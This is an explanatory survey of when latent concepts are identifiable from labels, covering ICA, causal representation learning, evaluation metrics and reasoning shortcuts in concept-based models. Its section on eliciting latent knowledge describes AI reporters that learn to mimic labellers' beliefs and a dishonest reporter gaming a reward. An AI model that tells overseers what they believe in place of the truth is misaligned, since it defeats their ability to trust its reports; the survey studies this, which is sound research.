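# Can latent concepts be identified from labels? What independent component analysis and causal representation learning guarantee

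## What does it mean to identify a latent concept?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when unlimited data would determine its value. This matters for neural networks, which convert an input, such as a photograph, into lists of numbers called representations before making a prediction. Researchers would like to interpret these numbers as concepts, such as an object's colour or position. But a network can predict every label correctly even when each number mixes several concepts. Identifiability theory studies which assumptions rule out this mixing, and how much mixing remains possible when they rule out only some of it.

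Most of the answers come from two fields. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers hidden signals from their mixtures, assuming the signals are statistically independent. Causal representation learning also aims to recover hidden variables, but allows them to influence one another.

### The model

Suppose d unobserved numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d), the latent variables, produce an observation x through a mixing function g, so that x = g(z). For a photograph of a single ball, z might hold the ball's horizontal position, size and hue, while x holds the pixels. A concept is a latent variable, or a function of latent variables, that has a meaning of its own. Hue is a concept, and so is "large and red". Most theorems assume that g is invertible, so no two settings of the latent variables produce the same observation. Many observations also come with a label y.

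A predictor consists of an encoder f, which maps x to a representation ẑ = f(x), and a head, which maps ẑ to a prediction of y. Since x = g(z), the representation is also a function of the true latent variables, ẑ = f(g(z)) = h(z). In practice we can't observe h, because we don't observe z, but every claim about recovering concepts is a claim about h. Under the standard definition, as stated in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), the encoder identifies the latent variables up to a class of maps G if h belongs to G.

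### A property of the model, not of the algorithm

In the classical definition, a model is identifiable if two different parameter values never give the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because a long enough run of flips reveals that probability. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. No number of flips and no estimation method can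 distinguish these two cases, because they give the same distribution of observations. The flips do determine the ratio, so the pair (μ, σ) is identifiable up to a common scaling.

Two models can also predict the same distribution of observations but disagree about which concept produced a given observation. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with two possible observations, u and v. In the first model, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3, while concept b occurs the rest of the time and always produces v. In the second, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. Both models predict u and v half the time each. When v is observed, a and b are equally likely under the first model, but d is certain under the second.

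The rival explanations differ in how noisy the step from concept to observation is. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the analysis is simpler without noise, because anyone who knows g can invert it to recover z. If there is noise, knowing g exactly gives only a probability distribution over z. *Beyond ICA* (2026) therefore ranks guarantees by what they recover. The lowest level is the distribution of the latent variables, the next is the mechanism that generates the data, and the highest is the latent value behind each observation.

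Restricting the mixing functions, the latent distributions, or both can shrink the ambiguity. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, proved which ambiguity remains when the mixing functions are invertible. If two models with mixing functions g and g′ fit the data equally well, going from z to x through g and back through the inverse of g′ maps one latent space to the other. The remaining ambiguity is exactly the set of such maps that arise from two permitted mixing functions and turn one permitted latent distribution into another. For instance, if the latent distribution is fixed as a standard Gaussian, rescaling a coordinate is ruled out because it changes the distribution, but rotations remain possible because they leave it unchanged.

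A predictor trained on labels reaches the population optimum when it has the lowest possible loss on infinite data. This is the counterpart of fitting the distribution exactly, and most of the theorems concern only models at that optimum. Xi and Bloem-Reddy state that identifiability is an asymptotic property that no finite dataset achieves. It still matters because, without it, more data may not bring an estimate closer to the truth.

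### The ladder of ambiguities

Guarantees differ in the class of maps they allow for h. The table lists them from strongest to weakest. P is a permutation matrix, which reorders coordinates, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales coordinates and may flip their signs.

| What stays unknown | Form of h | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact recovery) | h(z) = z | Use the latent values themselves |
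| Order and scale | h(z) = PDz | Name each coordinate and compare distances along it |
| Order and one-variable functions | h(z) = (h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_d(z_π(d))), each h_j invertible, π a reordering | Name each coordinate and rank examples along it, up to direction |
| Mixing inside blocks | ẑ_B = h_B(z_B) for a block B of coordinates, h_B invertible | Name a group of coordinates, but none within it |
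| A linear map | h(z) = Az + b, A invertible | Fit a linear probe |
| An arbitrary invertible map | Any invertible h | Nothing that x did not already allow |

Recovery up to order and one-variable functions is called component-wise identifiability, or disentanglement. Block-identifiability is a weaker requirement, and *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) restates its definition from earlier work. A learned block must contain all the information about the true block and no other information. Disentanglement is the special case in which every block has size one.

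Recovery up to order and scale implies both block-identifiability and linear identifiability, but neither of those implies the other. Block-identifiability allows any smooth distortion within a block but no mixing between blocks, while linear identifiability allows linear mixing of all coordinates but no nonlinear distortion.

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier fitted to the representation using examples labelled with the concept. Under linear identifiability, the representation is ẑ = Az, so a concept that is a weighted sum of the latent variables, c = aᵀz, is also a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, c = (aᵀA⁻¹)ẑ. The probe learns these new weights. However, the individual coordinates of ẑ need not mean anything, and a concept that is nonlinear in z is also nonlinear in ẑ. At the weakest level of identifiability, the representation retains all the information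 about z, but so do the pixels. A user has to learn the concept from labelled examples with a flexible model whether they start from the representation or the pixels.

How precisely latent variables must be identified depends on the task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy imagine two laboratories that fit equally good models to the same data, and call a task identifiable if both laboratories always get the same result. If each sets its latent variables to the same fixed value and generates a picture, the pictures will generally differ unless recovery is exact, because that value can represent different things in the two models. In a popular demonstration of disentanglement, a researcher changes one coordinate by a fixed amount and watches how the picture changes. The laboratories will agree for every such change only if their latent spaces differ by at most a constant shift, so this task isn't identifiable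 if the scale is unknown. Testing whether a recovered variable is independent of some observed quantity requires much less precise recovery, since applying an invertible function to that variable alone doesn't affect whether the two are independent.

Transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network on new data, requires different levels of identifiability for different methods. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) explains that, for a family of models that describe each dataset by a weighted sum of shared features, refitting the weights for a new dataset requires identifying the features only up to a linear map. A penalty that favours mostly zero weights makes sense only if the features are identified without linear mixing.

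### Consistent, or consistently correct

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims about trained networks that are both called "identifiability". Statistical identifiability up to a class of maps G means that any two encoders f and f′ that reach the population optimum agree up to some map h in G, so that f = h∘f′. Structural identifiability means that every encoder that reaches the optimum agrees with the true latent variables up to a map in G. The definitions also allow a small error ε, so a representation can be nearly identifiable.

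Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. For example, if two encoders each match the true latents up to a linear map, they also match each other up to a linear map. The converse is false. If a network with a one-number representation and a linear head is trained to predict y = z₁ + z₂, every run learns a multiple of z₁ + z₂ at the optimum. The runs agree up to scale, but none of them isolates z₁ or z₂.

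Training runs often disagree in practice. Squires and Ravikumar cite findings that the same sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a small number of active features, can extract very different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes. This alone does not prove that the ideal model is unidentifiable, since real training runs may stop short of the optimum.

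Structural claims also presuppose that true latent variables exist and that the assumed model contains the process that generated the data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call the belief in objectively real latent variables a philosophical position. An example from Joshi and colleagues shows why this matters. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all reasonable concepts for describing an electrical circuit. Temperature fixes resistance, and resistance and current together fix voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation with only temperature and current therefore loses no information. Whether it has found "the" concepts depends on the level of description someone wants, which can't be determined from the representation.

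### Two directions for labels

The theory uses labels in two ways, and theorems proved for one may not hold for the other. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) compares the two.

In one account, the label causes the latent variables (y → z). For example, a person's decision to write a seven shapes the slant and length of the strokes. In another example, a fair coin flip sets y to 0 or 1, each latent variable is drawn from a Gaussian with mean y and variance 1, and x = g(z). Most work on nonlinear ICA fits this account. It treats the label as an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity that changes the distribution of the latent variables, and assumes the latent variables are independent of one another once the label is fixed.

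In the other account, the latent variables cause the label (z → y). For example, an annotator tags an existing photograph according to what it shows. Ahuja and colleagues model this as y = Γz + noise, where each row of the matrix Γ defines one task, meaning one way of labelling the data. For yes-or-no labels, the weighted sums Γz determine the probability of a yes.

The two accounts imply opposite patterns of dependence. If the label causes the latent variables, they all shift with it, so they are correlated across the whole dataset but independent within each class. If the latent variables are independent and cause the label, fixing the label makes them dependent: if y = z₁ + z₂ and y = 0, then z₂ must equal −z₁. A proof that relies on independence within classes therefore does not cover labels caused by the latent variables. For photographs tagged by people, Ahuja and colleagues consider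 the second account, z → y, more natural.

### Measuring recovery

Researchers check these guarantees on simulated data, where they know z. The two most common scores are the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used MCC and nine used R².

R² measures recovery up to a linear map. It is the share of variance in each true latent variable that a linear regression on the learned coordinates explains. MCC measures one-to-one matching. *ICE-BeeM* describes three steps for calculating it: correlating every learned coordinate with every true one, finding the pairing with the largest total correlation, and averaging the correlations over the pairs. Researchers usually take absolute values so that a flipped sign doesn't lower the score.

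A small case shows how the scores come apart. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent with variance 1, and let the encoder rotate them by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Adding the two equations gives z₁ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2, and subtracting them gives z₂ = (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)/√2. A linear regression recovers both exactly, so R² = 1. But each learned coordinate has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each true one, so either pairing gives an MCC of about 0.71. This is the lowest score that any rotation of two such variables can produce, although it sounds respectable. With four latent variables, a rotation that mixes all four equally scores 0.5.

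MCC can also understate success. Suppose the encoder returns the cubes of two independent standard Gaussian variables, which is perfect component-wise recovery. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a standard Gaussian and its cube is about 0.77, barely above the score for the full mix. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 1. The choice between them does not always matter, since *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) reports almost identical results with both. Strongly correlated latent variables cause the opposite error by raising MCC even when the coordinates remain mixed.

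For blocks, researchers use a flexible regression instead of a linear one. In a simulation with three latent variables, Yao and colleagues regressed the true values on a learned block meant to hold z₁ and z₃, and obtained R² values of 0.86 and 0.87 for those two. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses both measures on one model, with MCC where the theory guarantees single coordinates and R² where it guarantees only a block.

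Real data usually has no known z to compare with, so researchers often compute MCC between two training runs that started from different random seeds, as *ICE-BeeM* does for image datasets. This tests only statistical identifiability. Two runs of the network that learns only z₁ + z₂ would score a perfect 1, even though neither recovers z₁ or z₂.

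## What do labels settle about a network's internal representation?

A network trained on labels makes predictions p(x) = c(f(x)), where f is the encoder and c is the head. The representation f(x) affects the loss only through these predictions. Labels therefore carry information about p, but many pairs (f, c) can produce the same p. Two networks with different internal variables can have the same loss if their heads compensate for the difference.

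### When a predictor determines a property of its encoder

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a predictor determines a property of its encoder, such as holding no information about a photograph's background. It starts from a class of admissible pairs of encoder and head, for example every pair that a given architecture can express. The fiber of a predictor p is the set of admissible pairs whose composite equals p, ignoring inputs that have probability zero. The condition is that, within each fiber, either every encoder has the property or none does.

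If the pairs in every fiber agree on whether the encoder has the property, then p determines the answer, because checking any pair that produces p gives the same result. If two pairs in one fiber disagree, no rule that uses only p can be right for both, because both produce the same p. A loss value determines even less than p does, since two predictors that err on different inputs can have the same average loss.

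One counterexample is enough to show that a property is undetermined, and there is a recipe for producing them. Take any encoder f with head c, and any extra quantity q(x), such as the type of background. Append q(x) to the representation and leave it out of the prediction:

f₊(x) = (f(x), q(x)) and c₊(u, v) = c(u).

Then c₊(f₊(x)) = c(f(x)) for every input, so no test of the predictions can distinguish the two networks. But f may contain no information about the background, while f₊ encodes it explicitly. The same step can also enlarge a compact representation, or make a rotation-invariant one sensitive to image rotation.

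Sevetlidis did this with trained networks. One classified celebrity photographs as smiling or not, with 93% accuracy. For each of the 39 other attributes in the dataset, such as baldness or glasses, Sevetlidis appended the attribute to the representation and trained linear probes to predict it from the original and extended versions. The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Appending an attribute always raised its AUC to 1.000, an average gain of 0.137, and left every smile prediction the same. Appending random numbers had almost no effect. In a second test, on a dataset of objects shown in four visual styles, appending the style raised a probe's accuracy at naming it from 67% to 100%, and on a similar dataset from 95% to 100%.

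The perfect scores were inevitable, as Sevetlidis acknowledges, because each probe could read off the appended value. The scores before appending are more informative. The smile classifier was trained without labels for the other attributes, but probes could still predict them from its representation with an average AUC of about 0.86, ranging from 0.68 for big lips to 0.98 for baldness. So a trained encoder can retain a good deal of information that its label doesn't require. Some of this information may come from the network's starting weights, which were pretrained on a large and varied image collection.

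Even without appended coordinates, a network's internal representation can change while its predicted labels stay the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The width stayed the same, and so did the predicted class of every training image.

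### Three independent variables and one label

Knowing the distribution of the latent variables doesn't always remove this freedom. Suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent standard Gaussian variables, x = g(z) for an invertible g, and the probability of a yes label depends only on the sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃. One optimal network has an encoder that recovers z exactly and a head that adds the three coordinates and converts the sum to a probability.

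Now rotate the latent space by 60 degrees about the axis through (1, 1, 1). The new coordinates are

z₁′ = (2z₁ − z₂ + 2z₃)/3,

z₂′ = (2z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃)/3,

z₃′ = (−z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃)/3.

Each new coordinate has variance (4 + 4 + 1)/9 = 1, and each pair has covariance (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so z′ has the same distribution as z. Adding the three equations gives z₁′ + z₂′ + z₃′ = z₁ + z₂ + z₃. An encoder that outputs z′ with the same width and the same head therefore gives the same label probability for every input.

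Even with unlimited labelled data and the knowledge that the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, no one could tell whether z or its rotated copy z′ was the original. A mixing function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same observations from z′ as g does from z. The rotated encoder has R² = 1 but an MCC of only 0.67.

Any other angle about this axis works equally well. If training can also adjust the head's weights, any rotation about any axis works, because new weights can compensate for it. The example relies on the latent variables being Gaussian.

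### How many numbers the classes can fix

In the example, the label determined one number per input, the sum, and left the other two dimensions free. Labels with more classes can determine more numbers. A classifier with K classes outputs K probabilities that add up to 1, so any K − 1 of them determine the last. Unlimited labelled data would reveal these K − 1 numbers for each input, or at most nine for ten digit classes, and the labels contain no further information about that input.

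If there are more than K − 1 continuous latent variables and the label probabilities vary continuously with them, some different latent settings must give the same probabilities. An encoder can merge or rearrange those settings without increasing the loss.

K − 1 is only an upper limit. When every image's label is certain, the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and give no information beyond the class. A perfectly clear handwritten seven is labeled "seven" whatever its slant. The limit applies only to continuous variables, since a label with four classes can fully encode two yes-or-no concepts.

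With 1,000 classes the limit is 999, which may well exceed the number of latent variables. The probabilities could then determine z up to an invertible map, the weakest level of identifiability. Stronger identifiability requires assumptions about the head or the latent variables. For example, if the head is linear and there are enough sufficiently varied classes, theorems show that optimal encoders differ only by a linear map.

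### What is true and what the labeller believes

The argument so far has assumed that labels determine the predictor everywhere, but real labels cover only some situations and leave the predictor undetermined in the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution.

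One of their examples is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the standard epidemic model, infections peak at about 30% of the population for the first pair of values and under 5% for the second.

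"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports a similar problem in real data, using 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes. The models had similar accuracy on British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on non-British participants. A model's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

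Underspecification causes a particular difficulty when the labels are human judgements. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction network forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Its internal variables may reflect events that the camera doesn't show, such as a thief swapping the diamond for a fake. To read out that information, the developers add a second head, the reporter, which answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers, but only for scenes they understand completely.

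Two reporters fit these answers perfectly. The "direct translator" converts the network's internal variables into an answer about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. Let t(x) be the truth and b(x) the labeller's belief, which is used as the training label. If b(x) = t(x) on every training example, a reporter that computes t has the same loss as one that computes b. But if someone swaps the diamond for a fake that no viewer could spot, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

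A truthful reporter and a simulator of the labellers fit correct labels equally well, but predictable labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If labellers make the same predictable error on 2% of the examples, the truthful reporter is scored as wrong on those examples and the simulator isn't.

Better training data can rule out some simulators. For example, one person could tamper with the camera in a way that fools other viewers and then supply the true label. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideally careful viewer, who would check for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but explaining everything the prediction network has learned might require far more computation than training it did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, but that model might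 have no variable for "diamond", and someone would still have to work out which function of its variables corresponds to the concept.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone are not enough and that training must also favour the direct translator in some other way. They count a strategy as failed once they find one plausible counterexample, so their argument shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would.

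Finding a suitable preference has also proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction network's internal state. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a scenario that fits the footage.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a later reply, formalises the problem by defining an honest answer as the one an AI system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in all situations reproduces the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly. Random errors need not have this effect, because no system can learn to predict them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training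 but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce either an honest system or one that reproduces the evaluator's judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, even if every label is right. Its answers will then be wrong on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

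The result for a perfect evaluator covers only "indifferent" methods, those with no reason to favour honest systems, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proofs also assume that the AI system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they exclude the case of a model that has no variable for "diamond".

To favour honesty, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling the model how good each evaluator is, and then asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal one. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly beyond the best evaluator in training, which can't be checked using the training labels.

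### Which restrictions shrink the ambiguity

Real networks can't use every possible encoder and head, because they have a fixed width, a simple head and a particular training procedure. The fiber criterion can account for these restrictions, since each one removes encoder-head pairs from the admissible class. Sevetlidis notes that a property can become identifiable once the remaining pairs in each fiber agree on it. How much a restriction helps depends on which pairs it removes.

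If a representation already uses all its coordinates, fixing its width prevents anyone from adding more. The rotation in the Gaussian example is still possible, because both encoders have three coordinates.

Labels can determine more about the representation if the head is restricted. Suppose the head is one-to-one on the representations that occur, so that different representations always give different predictions. If two such networks have the same predictor, each network's representation determines the prediction, which determines the other network's representation, so the two encoders differ only by an invertible map. Sevetlidis uses this to show that the predictor then determines the encoder's invariances. For example, flipping an image leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the prediction unchanged. But the condition is demanding. A linear head doesn't automatically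 meet it, and a two-class head, which outputs one number, can meet it only if the encoder has discarded everything except that number.

Penalties during training also narrow the choice of representation. Sevetlidis tested several on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs labeled waterbird or landbird, with water or land in the background. Sevetlidis chose penalized networks that matched ordinarily trained ones in validation accuracy and loss. The table gives averages over ten runs. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the representation varies, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

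| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy of a probe for the background | Effective rank | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 | 59.0% |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 | 55.2% |
| Variational information bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 | 54.5% |
| Penalty for changing when the image is altered | 89.0% | 89.3% | 20.8 | 63.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 89.3% | 18.7 | 60.0% |

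The two bottleneck methods, which limit how much information passes through the representation, reduced it to about two directions. A probe could still identify the background more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so compressing a representation doesn't guarantee that it loses the unwanted information. Networks that encoded less background information were not more accurate on the hardest group, but accuracy on that group varied so much between runs that this is weak evidence. The networks also made somewhat different predictions, so the study compares similar predictors rather than pairs within one fiber.

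Ordinary training favors some solutions over others, and Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how some of these tendencies affect the hidden representation in networks with two linear layers. Such a network predicts W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the encoder and W₂ is the head. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, so a wide range of hidden representations fit the labels equally well. Requiring the smallest total squared weights leaves only one of them, up to rotation and reflection. Requiring predictions to withstand random noise in the weights also leaves only one, up to rotation and reflection, but it can be a different one.

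Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise narrows the choice, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every pair in the fiber. Sensitivity to noise in the weights can differ between pairs, because that noise affects each layer separately. With a single hidden neuron, for example, weights of 10 and 0.1 have the same product as weights of 1 and 1. But the neuron's activity is ten times larger in the first network, so a small error in the second weight shifts the output ten times as much. Braun and colleagues similarly found that, in nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits, adding unused neurons or rescaling existing ones didn't affect test error but made the networks more sensitive to noise in their weights.

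Small weights make training runs more consistent, but the runs can still agree without recovering the latent variables, as with the earlier network that learned only z₁ + z₂. This can happen even when the hidden layer has enough neurons to represent every latent variable. If a two-layer linear network receives z₁, z₂ and z₃ as inputs and learns to predict their sum, every hidden neuron in the solution with the smallest weights computes a multiple of that sum. The rotation ambiguity disappears only because the hidden layer discards the other two dimensions.

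## Can discrete concepts be recovered from labels computed from them?

The rotations in the Gaussian example were possible because the latent variables were continuous. Many concepts take only a few values, such as the digit in an image or whether a traffic light is red. There are finitely many ways to confuse such concepts, so researchers can count the ones that leave every label correct.

A concept-based model is a network whose encoder outputs discrete concepts and whose head computes the label from those concepts alone. In a concept bottleneck model, the best-known type, developers often supply labels for the concepts as well, but these are expensive to collect. In a neuro-symbolic model, developers usually write the rule that links concepts to labels into the head and train the encoder on the final labels only. The correct rule often doesn't force the encoder to find the correct concepts,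 because wrong concepts can also yield the right labels. Researchers call such a set of wrong concepts a reasoning shortcut.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If the encoder classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But if an ambulance used the same encoder, and its rule allowed it to cross red lights in an emergency, it would then drive on with a pedestrian in the road.

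### When the rule is known

Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the same encoder classifies each image separately as 0 or 1. It can map the digits 0 and 1 to outputs in only four ways. For each mapping, the table shows the labels that the correct rule computes from the encoder's outputs for the pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

| How the encoder reads the digits | Sum | Parity of the sum |
|---|---|---|
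| Correctly | 0, 1, 2 | even, odd, even |
| 0 as 1, and 1 as 0 | 2, 1, 0 | even, odd, even |
| Both as 0 | 0, 0, 0 | even, even, even |
| Both as 1 | 2, 2, 2 | even, even, even |

If the training labels are sums, only the correct reading fits them. If the labels indicate only whether the sum is even or odd, the swapped reading fits equally well, and no amount of data can rule it out.

This result depends on the encoder processing each image separately. An encoder that takes both images together can map each pair of digits to any pair with the same label. For parity, that gives two options for each of the four ordered pairs, or 16 possible mappings, of which 15 are wrong. Even the sum no longer determines the digits, because the encoder can map (0,1) to (1,0). When the encoder is unrestricted, labels determine the concepts only if no two combinations of concepts share a label. Sums of two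 digits from 0 to 9 fail this condition because there are 100 combinations but only 19 possible sums.

If the same encoder reads both images, all ten digits can be recovered from labels that give the sum of the two digits. Let a(d) be the value the encoder outputs for digit d. When both images show d, the label is 2d and the head computes a(d) + a(d) = 2a(d). The output matches the label only if a(d) = d.

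The argument works only if the training data include pairs in which both digits are the same. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a dataset containing only the pairs (0,6) and (2,8). An encoder trained on it could read both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, and still get every sum right.

Marconato and colleagues review a more general version of this argument, for inputs made of k images that share an encoder. It requires the rule to give different labels to (c, …, c) and (c′, …, c′) whenever c and c′ differ. When the label error is small, the concept error is then at most proportional to its k-th root. For example, suppose k = 2 and the encoder misreads a digit in a small fraction ε of its images. The condition guarantees a wrong label only when the encoder misreads both images in a repeated pair in the same way, which happens at a rate of about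 ε². A label error of 1% may therefore limit the concept error only to about 10%. The number of training examples sufficient for a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ. If the rule fails the condition, the model can predict every label correctly while getting every concept wrong, as with the swapped reading.

Parity fails the condition because the sum of two equal digits is always even. A shared encoder gives the right parity for every pair if it preserves every digit's parity or reverses every digit's. For digits 0 to 9, either option leaves five possible values for each digit, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 readings fit the labels perfectly, and only one is correct.

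### When the model also learns the rule

In many concept-based models, the head has to learn the rule from the same labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Concept values then have no fixed names, because the head can compensate if the encoder consistently encodes a 0 as a 1. The paper's definition therefore treats a model as correct if each learned concept matches one true concept, up to the order of the concepts and a one-to-one renaming of their values, and the learned rule undoes those changes. This is the discrete version of component-wise identifiability. A joint reasoning shortcut is any encoder and head that together predict the training labels perfectly but do not meet this definition.

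By this standard, swapping 0 and 1 is harmless, since a person could rename the values after seeing a few examples. But a joint shortcut appears if the images can also show a 2. The encoder can then map both 0 and 2 to "0", which preserves the parity of every sum, and no renaming can separate the two digits.

Even when the head learns the addition rule, the labels force the encoder to give each digit from 0 to 9 a different value. If two different digits d and e had the same value, the head would receive identical inputs for (d,d) and (e,e), so it couldn't output 2d for one and 2e for the other. Since the ten values are distinct, the labels also determine the head's output for every pair.

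For the parity of two digits from 0 to 3, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rule is known and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when the model learns it. The count of 63 matches a hand count if the encoder may also swap its two outputs. A shared encoder can read the digits in 2 × 2⁴ = 32 ways that always give the right parity. Swapping the outputs doubles this to 64, and one of these is the correct reading, which leaves 63 shortcuts.

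The second figure overstates the difference because most joint shortcuts differ only in how the rule treats concept values that the encoder never outputs. Without these duplicates, about 127 remain, twice as many as when the rule is known. The ratio grows with the number of digits. For digits 0 to 7, there are about 262,000 shortcuts with a known rule and 4.2 million distinct joint shortcuts.

### When the count guarantees recovery

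The general counting theorem follows the same logic as these examples. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the encoder's reading of it, β the head's rule and β* the true rule. Bortolotti and colleagues count the pairs (α, β) for which

β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g that occurs in the training data,

and subtract the pairs that are correct up to order and renaming. The remainder is the number of joint shortcuts. If the rule is known, β is fixed at β* and only one pair, the one with the correct reading, is subtracted.

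The theorem assumes invertibility, here only of the concepts, meaning that each input determines its concepts. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 violates this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the rule is deterministic, so each combination of concepts has exactly one label. Annotators who label identical scenes differently violate this second assumption.

The count covers only encoders that assign a single reading to each combination. Real encoders output probabilities, so they could also divide their probability between several readings. To exclude this, Bortolotti and colleagues add a condition on the head called extremality. Suppose the encoder divides its probability between two concept combinations that lead to different labels. Extremality requires that no label then receive a higher probability than the head would give if the encoder put all its probability on one of the two.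 Their identifiability theorem states that if the count is zero and the head satisfies extremality, every model that maximises the likelihood of the labels on infinite data has the correct concepts and rule, up to order and renaming.

DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, satisfies extremality because its head adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that give each label. If its encoder puts 60% on (0,1) and 40% on (0,2), the head gives the sum 1 a probability of only 60%, so hedging lowers the likelihood. The original definition also allows the two label probabilities to be equal, so a head that rounded 60% up to certainty would satisfy it, even though its encoder could hedge without lowering the likelihood. The later overview by Marconato and colleagues rules out such heads by requiring the probability under hedging to be strictly lower.

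### What trained models learn

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks. The label in MNIST-Add is the sum of two handwritten digits, and in MNIST-SumParity it is only whether that sum is even or odd. The third task uses Clevr, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Rules such as "there is a large cube and a large cylinder" sort the scenes into three classes.

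The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect predictions. The concept scores use the best matching between learned and true values. DeepProbLog was given the rule, while the other two models learned it. None received concept labels.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| MNIST-Add | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
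| MNIST-Add | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-SumParity | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| MNIST-SumParity | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| MNIST-SumParity | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

On addition, where the theory predicts no shortcuts, these models learned both the labels and the concepts. But the guarantee was fragile in practice. Removing a small entropy term from the concept bottleneck model's training loss left its label score at 0.98 but lowered its concept score to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37.

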